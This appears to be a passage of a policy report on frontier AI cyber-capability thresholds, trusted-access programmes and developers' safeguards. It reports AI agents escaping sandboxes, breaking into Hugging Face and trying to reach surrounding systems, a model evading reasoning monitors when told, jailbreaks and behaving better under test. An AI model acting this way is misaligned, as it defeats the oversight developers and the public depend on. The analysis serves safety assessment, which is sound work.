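Trials are slow and need many people. Suppose 10 percent of novices could complete an attack with a search engine and 30 percent could do so with the model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 62 people in each group. By the time they finished, the developer might have a better model. Volunteers might also use the model less skilfully or give up sooner than a gang expecting a large ransom, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

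Many testers use substitutes. Liu and colleagues used Cybench puzzles, arguing that they correspond to the separate technical skills an attack requires. But the model solved the puzzles alone, so the experiment did not measure what a person could do with its help. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker either.

Once a model is capable enough, tests on a cyber range can partly replace a trial with novices. If a model can take over a network unaided, a novice needs few skills beyond getting it running and pointing it at a victim. The lack of trials is more serious for models that can complete only some of the steps, because nobody knows whether a novice could manage the rest.

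### How quickly results go out of date

AISI also estimates how fast cyber capabilities are growing. It labels each task in its suite with the time a human expert would need, using measured times for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rate on each task to calculate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it would complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

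In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI said it was unclear whether their results reflected a faster trend or a single jump.

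The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate from Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, but for tasks that models complete 50 percent of the time.

With a doubling time of eight months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and with 4.7 months it grows by a factor of nearly six. The Forum has suggested reassessing models when their capabilities in general have grown by a certain factor, and four is one of the factors it has suggested. A developer that applied this factor to the time horizon would need to reassess its models about every nine months under AISI's February estimate.

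The estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, few of those have measured human completion times, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be for the model to start failing. A doubling time can help a developer decide when to test again, but it can't show whether a particular model has reached a threshold.

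### From results to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing models on five tasks, which it treats as strong indicators that a model may have reached the non-expert or the automation threshold.

| Ability | Evidence from the tests described here | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | Models complete long attacks in AISI's ranges | Testers have paid little attention to reconnaissance |
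| Finding a zero-day | GPT-6 Astra found several in real software | Nobody knows how many it missed |
| Developing complex malware | No direct evidence | None of these tests isolates the skill |
| Gaining privileges and moving through a network | Models took over The Last Ones and reached the research administrator's account in Zero Energy | Nobody was defending the network |
| Attacking a hardened target alone | Both Astra models solved Zero Energy | They began further inside than AISI intended |

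None of the five covers fraud, although Meta has a threshold for it. Avoiding detection isn't listed by name either, and it is the skill that a cyber range without defenders is least able to test.

The publicly available tools that developers compare their models against also improve quickly. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

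The Forum advises developers to judge all of this evidence together, because one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has reached a threshold. It also says it "remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed". Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and reach opposite conclusions from identical results. A developer could limit its discretion by stating before the tests how it will interpret the results. For example, it might say that one verified takeover of a hardened range puts a model over the automation threshold, but that ten failures don't show the model is below it. The Forum suggests linking threat models to particular tests, but it doesn't ask developers to commit to such a rule.

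## What safeguards are supposed to follow once a threshold is reached?

Once a model reaches a cyber threshold, its developer is supposed to add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five groups: limiting what the model can do, training how it behaves, detecting misuse, controlling access, and strengthening defenders. Developers generally use several at once, because an attacker who gets past one may still fail at the next. The Forum doesn't recommend a particular combination and warns that many of the measures need more research to show that they work.

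### Changing the model

The most thorough safeguard would be a model that had never learned to attack computers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes three ways to limit a capability: removing dangerous material from the training data, making the finished model "unlearn" particular knowledge, or producing a specialised model with only the skills its users need. The Forum's cyber report adds a fourth, training the model on plausible but false information. It describes such methods as largely experimental and says few developers use them against cyber misuse.

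The main obstacle to unlearning cyber skills is that they are dual use, so defenders would lose the model's help too. The skills also may not come from hacking material. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview to its general strength at coding and reasoning, which no developer would want to remove. Unlearning is also fragile, since anyone who can retrain the model may restore the lost knowledge with a small set of examples.

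Developers now routinely train models to be less likely to use their abilities for harm, though the abilities themselves remain. They show the model examples of good responses, then reward it for responses that human reviewers or another AI system rate as better. The model might learn to refuse to write ransomware but still explain how a common attack on databases works and how to prevent it.

However, this training is shallow. Users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by rewording a request or dividing it into steps. The Frontier Model Forum also cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo the training. If a developer makes the model refuse more often, it also refuses more legitimate users.

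### Filters and monitoring

Developers therefore add separate filters, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers. The simplest is a language model told to look for dangerous content, which is quick to set up but expensive to run on every request. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to build but costs less to run. A linear probe, a small statistical test on the model's internal calculations, is cheaper still, but it usually needs retraining for each new model and may miss unfamiliar cases.

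When a filter flags an exchange as suspicious, the developer can block the answer, end the session, ask a person to review it or, in severe cases, contact the police. Developers also monitor accounts over time, because a user may ask for increasingly specific exploit techniques without any single request looking alarming. Attackers can respond by spreading their requests over several accounts. Even so, filters and monitoring are much more mature than methods for removing a capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use them on models they sell.

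Filters are harder to build for cyber than for biology. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen more contagious, so a developer can block nearly all such questions and inconvenience only a small number of researchers. But security workers routinely ask for exploits. The maker of the hospitals' login program needs one to confirm that a reported flaw is real and to check that the patch works. The criminal gang could ask for the same code in the same words. According to the Frontier Model Forum, effective screening often has to consider who is asking, what the target is and whether the request concerns one of the bottlenecks in an attack.

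Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Let m be the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and w the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. The malicious share of all flagged requests is then:

cm ÷ (cm + w(1 − m))

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious and the filter catches 95 percent of those. This table shows the results we would expect from a million requests, 100 of them malicious, at three assumed false-alarm rates.

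| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Malicious requests caught | False alarms | Malicious share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At the 1 percent rate, the developer would block about 105 legitimate requests for every malicious one. If staff reviewed the flagged requests instead, at five minutes each, they would need about 840 hours. The 0.01 percent rate may be achievable in biology, where dangerous requests stand out more. In cyber, the developer would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold without missing more attackers.

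Adding a second filter with the same error rates would raise the malicious share from 0.9 to 47 percent if the two filters made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would probably overlap, because both filters would rate a request for a working exploit as equally suspicious.

### Trusted access

A developer can reduce false alarms by finding out who is making the requests. Suppose security professionals account for 80 percent of the false alarms at the 1 percent false-alarm rate. If the developer verifies these professionals and exempts them from the filter, the malicious share of the remaining flagged requests rises to 4.5 percent. The developer can then keep the filter strict for everyone else.

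In February 2026, the Forum's cyber report described "trusted access" programmes of this kind as pilots. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about cyber work. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported the launch of its two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August.

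Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it didn't plan to release the model generally. It had already used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

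In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wrote at the time that a general release at that level of capability would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed the filters on Anthropic's less capable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the merged programme's three tiers.

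| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the Astra models | For individuals, proof of identity and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit development and authorised attacks, specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on Astra | Separate approval and stronger verification |
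| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis and confirming flaws | Proof of identity |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Business verification and phishing-resistant sign-in |
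| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The fewest blocks | Review together with the US government |

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Anthropic's first two tiers have sign-in and identity requirements. Red Team members still can't use the models to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

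OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid account and a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Members may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires additional approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved network addresses.

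These checks can fail. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users and asked them to reapply after it found a technical fault in its verification process. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse. More generally, the Frontier Model Forum notes that people can fake credentials or change jobs, and that an attacker may be inside a legitimate organisation.

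A test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much depends on the checks. The model made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage cyber operations. With the public safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 attempts (68 percent) succeeded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate without any safeguards as 67.6 percent.

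The Red Team filters did not measurably limit the model on these tasks. An attacker who obtained such an account would face only the remaining blocks on the most dangerous actions and any monitoring. The public result is encouraging but incomplete, because a filter that blocked every security question would also have stopped all 50 attempts. An outsider would also need the filter's false alarm rate to judge it.

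Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. For now, it exempts organisations already approved to use its Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 models without data retention. It plans to replace this exemption with a system in which companies store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

Google is one of Glasswing's launch partners. Its closest equivalent before Glasswing was Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model it offered to selected organisations for research in April 2025.

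### Strengthening defenders

The Forum's fifth group of safeguards is meant to make attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attackers use. Developers can share information about misuse, fund repairs to widely used software and give defenders better tools. Trusted access belongs partly to this group because it does the last of these.

According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of them have so far been rated high or critical in severity. The partners' figures come from only 33 reports, so the true total is probably much higher.

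Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 released patches, or about 7 percent of the vulnerabilities. That count may miss some repairs, but Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports a higher patching rate for a smaller project in which experts check the model's findings and help write the patches. The project identified 1,885 issues in open-source software, and maintainers have accepted 458 patches.

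### Are small organisations shut out?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that smaller organisations may lack the staff to get through a demanding vetting process, and that the best defences may go only to those with money. A large bank in Glasswing, for example, could search its software with Mythos Preview months before a small hospital had access to anything similar.

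OpenAI made much the same argument against limiting access to a few. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI, in its April action plan, favoured wide access with tighter controls rather than a small list of approved organisations. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued in support that attackers already benefit from mid-range models. If that is right, withholding the best model from defenders does little to slow attackers.

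OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million Anthropic fund, paid in credits for the company's models, for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. Anthropic also opened its Defense tier to smaller firms and individual researchers in October, and aims to answer their applications within a few days.

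Anthropic could also defend its original selection. Many of the organisations it added in June maintain software that others rely on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. If the maker of the login program finds and fixes a flaw, all 200 hospitals can benefit without applying for anything.

These replies address the criticism about price better than the one about staff, because a hospital without a security team can't do much with free credits. The companies still decide who qualifies, and an independent security researcher can't apply for either company's Red tier, however good their record.

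### Checking that the safeguards work

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together. Separate tests can show, for instance, how many malicious requests a filter catches and how many of its alarms are false. Tests of the whole system can reveal failures that the separate tests miss. For example, three safeguards that each stop 90 percent of attacks let through 1 attack in 1,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 10 if the same rewording defeats all three.

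In the basic test, the developer sends the model requests it should refuse, requests it should answer cautiously and requests it should answer in full. The last group shows whether the model refuses too often. Testers repeat these requests, spread them over long conversations and combine them with known jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules). Specialists in both hacking and AI then try to get around the safeguards on the system that customers will use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers give these specialists at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the results err on the side of caution.

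Developers can also hire outside firms to test their safeguards, or pay rewards to people who report ways around them. They have to keep testing after release because attackers find new methods. The Forum suggests that tests of safeguards may stay useful longer than tests of capabilities, which can saturate. That seems right only if testers update their attacks as often as real attackers do.

The Forum's guidance doesn't set a pass mark for safeguards. Some developers have begun to estimate the remaining risk by combining test results with experts' views of how many attackers there are and how hard they would try. Others write a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient, as Anthropic did for its Claude 4 models. Both approaches make the reasoning easier to examine, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

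### Protecting the model itself

Filters and identity checks work only while the model stays on computers the developer controls. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run it without them and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

The Forum's cyber report explicitly excludes measures that protect models from compromise, such as jailbreak prevention and secure access protocols. Excluding jailbreak prevention is odd, since the same report recommends testing safeguards against jailbreaks. The Forum's 2025 report on mitigations also excludes organisational security. Both reports leave security that matches the strength of likely attackers for further work, so a developer could follow them closely and still have no guidance on how well to protect the weights of a model that reaches a cyber threshold.

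The companies have set some of their own standards. In 2025 Google DeepMind's framework recommended the second of five security levels for a model that reaches the framework's cyber threshold. The levels come from the research organisation RAND, which designed the second to stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort. The ransomware gang that Murray and colleagues modelled is one step above those hackers on the matching scale for attackers, and state intelligence services are higher still.

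Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The standard was meant to protect model weights from criminal gangs, but not from the most capable states. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would give staff more time to notice a theft. OpenAI's framework requires security controls for models that reach its High cyber threshold, and its April 2026 action plan makes the security of frontier models one of five priorities.

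## What did developers do when their models neared or crossed the cyber thresholds?

Developers usually added safeguards or limited access when a model came near a cyber threshold, but they decided for themselves what their rules required. Google concluded that two generations of Gemini had come close to its threshold without reaching it. OpenAI classified one model as High in February 2026 and another as Critical in September, and released both with extra safeguards. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, when its main policy no longer contained a cyber threshold.

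### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below its actual threshold, which is meant to give warning some time before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber uplift level 1 but had not reached the level itself. Google thought a later version might reach it within months, and said it was testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Because Google judged the model below the threshold, its framework did not require those safeguards before release.

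Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, but the public did not learn of its safety tests until Google published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later.

Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, got the same rating. It solved nearly all the hard challenges in Google's older set of hacking tests, but it didn't solve any challenge in a newer, harder set from start to finish. Replacing a test that models have mastered is sensible, but a developer that responds to high scores by writing harder tests can keep concluding that its models are below the threshold, especially when the threshold is as loosely worded as Google's. AISI had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, but Google decided the rating.

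### GPT-5.3-Codex reaches High

In November 2025 OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but below its High threshold, and predicted that its models would cross the threshold soon. It gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same rating in December. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

OpenAI described that decision in two ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026). The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, is the better guide to what OpenAI knew. There, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was taking precautions because it could not rule this out.

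An outside test supports the view that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating was a precaution. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model did well on narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and explaining it, but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks. Irregular called the High rating a conservative way to release the model. Seven months later, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

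OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model rated High is released. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* reports that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI sent requests that the monitors flagged as high risk to the less capable GPT-5.2 and reserved some advanced uses for vetted customers. These safeguards were in place on the day of release, but the framework does not specify how effective they had to be.

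### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need other safeguards too?

The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, claimed within days that OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore California's SB 53. It said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Its tests and experts had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and OpenAI had not followed it.

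Three passages of the OpenAI framework bear on the dispute.

The first is the table of cyber thresholds. Its column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for High models. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in a different column, which explains the risk. OpenAI can argue that the safeguard addresses that risk and is unnecessary without it, but the list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy.

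The second passage helps OpenAI's case somewhat. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Because this requirement appears in the autonomy entry, OpenAI may have meant it to apply only to models capable of long-range autonomy, although read alone it would apply to every High model, including those OpenAI had already treated as High in biology.

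The third passage suggests a way OpenAI could have avoided the argument. The framework lists several claims a company could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could have put its test results into a safeguards report and relied on that claim. On this reading, OpenAI has to demonstrate the model's lack of autonomy in the report, so it can't use that lack as a reason to skip the report.

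OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out the cyber capability, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because its tests had not found any. It had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, and the same system card advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, although Irregular's results make OpenAI's factual claim plausible, since a model that completes no long attack scenario probably can't run a severe attack alone.

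OpenAI has kept to its interpretation. In September, it said its framework required internal safeguards for Astra because of both the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously".

### Anthropic drops a promise, then holds back a model

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it were ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy would not oblige it to stop if a competitor were level or ahead.

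Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company paused while its competitors continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were moving so fast. Anthropic had also expected governments to set rules in the meantime, but they mostly had not. It also found that it often could not tell from tests whether a model was safely below a threshold.

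Chris Painter, director of policy at METR, told TIME that he understood the change but saw it as a bad sign, because it suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed lines, danger could rise gradually without ever reaching a point that prompted a warning.

A more basic criticism is that the pledge was meant for periods of competition. A company with no serious rivals gives up little by pausing, so a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. But if it no longer intended to honour the promise, it had little reason to keep it in print, and changing the text openly gave customers and regulators a chance to respond.

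Dropping the pledge probably had little direct effect on cyber risk, because Anthropic seems only ever to have listed cyber as a capability to monitor. The first test of its conduct came six weeks later, on 7 April, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

Anthropic's main policy contained no cyber threshold that required this caution, though the company may have had duties under its separate compliance framework. AISI tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it was well ahead of earlier models, so Anthropic had good reason to be cautious. Its response was arguably stricter than some companies' written thresholds would have required. But if it had decided otherwise, its partners and the public would have had no rule to rely on.

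### Twenty-seven days from warning to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

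OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most striking evidence for the rating, which came from laboratory tests against real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work.

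In the first test, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections and run code on the underlying computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

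Irregular's external tests were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The evidence that Astra could defeat hardened systems therefore came mainly from OpenAI's own experiments. Differences in time and computing power may explain why OpenAI's testers saw successes that Irregular did not.

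To its credit, OpenAI chose the Critical rating when it could have used these results to justify a lower one. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", and the expert tests described in detail involved two targets. But the rating was less burdensome by then than it would have been in early August, since OpenAI said in the same announcement that its safeguards were already sufficient for release.

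### The requirements for a Critical model

This table compares the April 2025 framework's main requirements for a Critical model with OpenAI's own account of what it did.

| What the framework says | What OpenAI reports doing | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements; continued the rest | Depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the standards |
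| Add safeguards during development, even for models only forecast to reach Critical | Isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and monitored all use of Astra with tools | Broadly, but OpenAI tightened controls after Astra had the capability |
| OpenAI "expects" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, then rated Astra under the old text | Expectation not met |
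| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Concluded by 1 September that its safeguards did so | OpenAI's own judgement |
| The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides | Reports that both steps took place | Yes |
| Publish the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for release | Published the system card on release day | Yes |

The word "halt" in the first and most important requirement suggests that all development of the model should stop, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It could reply that the duty ends once it has specified the standards, and that it had done so by the time it let any work continue. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, but it does not appear to have published a Critical standard that outsiders could compare with its practice.

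It is also unclear when the duty began. If it began on 1 September, when OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical, the new requirements were already in place. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that level, OpenAI needed the standards ready almost immediately. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that is "forecasted" to reach Critical, but it mentions a halt only in connection with the threshold itself.

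At least one of OpenAI's longest pauses had a cause other than the framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident involved other models, and OpenAI would presumably have needed to secure its training systems even if Astra had been harmless. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that the current version was Critical.

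OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs on hold on 18 August, and it moved safety research to the new systems first. The monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the work it covered. It was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were supposed to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after suspicious activity was detected. That is much less than the 12 hours Astra needed to take over the operating system, but an agent that already had an exploit could do damage in that time.

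### Was Astra safe enough to release?

OpenAI considered two ways releasing Astra could lead to severe harm: a criminal might use it for an attack, or it might attack something without anyone asking it to.

To guard against misuse, OpenAI combined training, filters, account monitoring and access limits. In a test of difficult jailbreaks, run without the filters, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, at least one would get past the model's training about 59 percent of the time, and the filters are meant to catch those cases.

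OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits despite its safeguards, and the company says it has since taken measures against them. Four private firms then looked for jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria and found none. This is useful evidence, since the firms could see which parts of the system had blocked their attempts. But OpenAI set the criteria itself and does not name the firms in its summary.

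The evidence on misaligned behaviour was more mixed. In a simulated test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitored Astra's written reasoning for signs that it was exceeding its instructions, but this safeguard was less dependable than it had been for Astra's predecessor, even though Astra was more dangerous. According to the system card, Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that it did this often of its own accord.

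The monitor runs alongside the model, so it may detect a harmful action only after the model has taken it. It also doesn't cover every way of using Astra. In some cases, OpenAI can alert the customer but can't pause the conversation automatically. The company acknowledged these gaps and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI limited who could use Astra for advanced security work. It planned to start with a small group of testers and later extend access to more defenders through its vetting programme. For other users, it accepted that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), these interruptions could affect long tasks unrelated to security.

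Outsiders can check that OpenAI applied these safeguards, but they have no agreed way to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained in 2025 that even the High standard was "super vague", because the framework never says how much assurance is enough. The problem is more serious at Critical, because the decision could have catastrophic consequences and the public can judge it only from a summary. OpenAI keeps the full safeguards report private, partly because it could help attackers.

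### A second Critical model

High became a routine rating after Astra. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, treated both as High and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models. At the end of the month it again paused training of its most powerful models after further incidents with its agents. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that training resumed in October with stronger protections and without internet access.

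On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, and rated it Critical, up from High for the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Cyber. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI first offered the model to some of the organisations it had already approved for advanced security work, and planned to give the rest access within weeks.

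The new model also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's development safeguards, which rely heavily on isolated virtual environments meant to keep a model's code away from other systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes controlled tests in which agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from such environments and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to patch its software and tighten its network restrictions, but the escapes mean that a Critical model could defeat at least some of the barriers OpenAI was using or considering.

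In a simulated test of whether it would stay within its task, GPT-6 Cyber avoided a forbidden target 99.93 percent of the time without special safety instructions and every time with them. Its predecessor had failed to avoid the target in about 5 percent of tests. OpenAI remains concerned that models may recognise a test and behave better than they would elsewhere.

OpenAI was apparently releasing a second Critical model under a text that it had expected to update before the first.

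### Judging a rule that changes

An assessor judging whether a company followed its framework needs the version in force on the day of the decision. For Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview, that is the April 2026 policy, which lacks the old pledge. For Astra, it is OpenAI's April 2025 text, even if the rewrite later removes the duty to halt development.

Judging a company only by the rules in force at the time is fair to it, but makes a perfect compliance record less informative, because a developer can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Assessors therefore need to record both whether a company followed its rules and whether it weakened them shortly before they would have applied. Anthropic broke no rule by dropping its pledge, but it gave up the commitment just as its models were becoming much better at hacking.

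Outsiders can still judge an open amendment more easily than a new interpretation of an existing text. Anthropic published its change and its reasons, so critics could respond before the next major model. OpenAI's view that misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy attracted attention only when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, too late for anyone who had relied on the list of requirements to object beforehand.

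A company can also write the exception into its rules in advance. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions leave plenty of room for judgement, but outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the exception. OpenAI did not cite this exception when it announced Astra.

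### The cases sorted

The table lists each commitment separately because a company can follow one part of its framework and neglect another. "Followed" is based on the company's published account where outsiders could not observe the work.

| Case and commitment | Who decided | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex: apply misuse safeguards at High | OpenAI | Irregular tested the model's abilities | Followed |
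| Astra: internal review and public disclosure | OpenAI's advisory group and leadership | Irregular and four unnamed firms contributed tests | Followed |
| Astra: halt development until standards exist | OpenAI | None published on this point | Followed on the company's own reading |
| Astra: sufficient safeguards before release | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Four firms tested for jailbreaks | Followed on the company's own reading |
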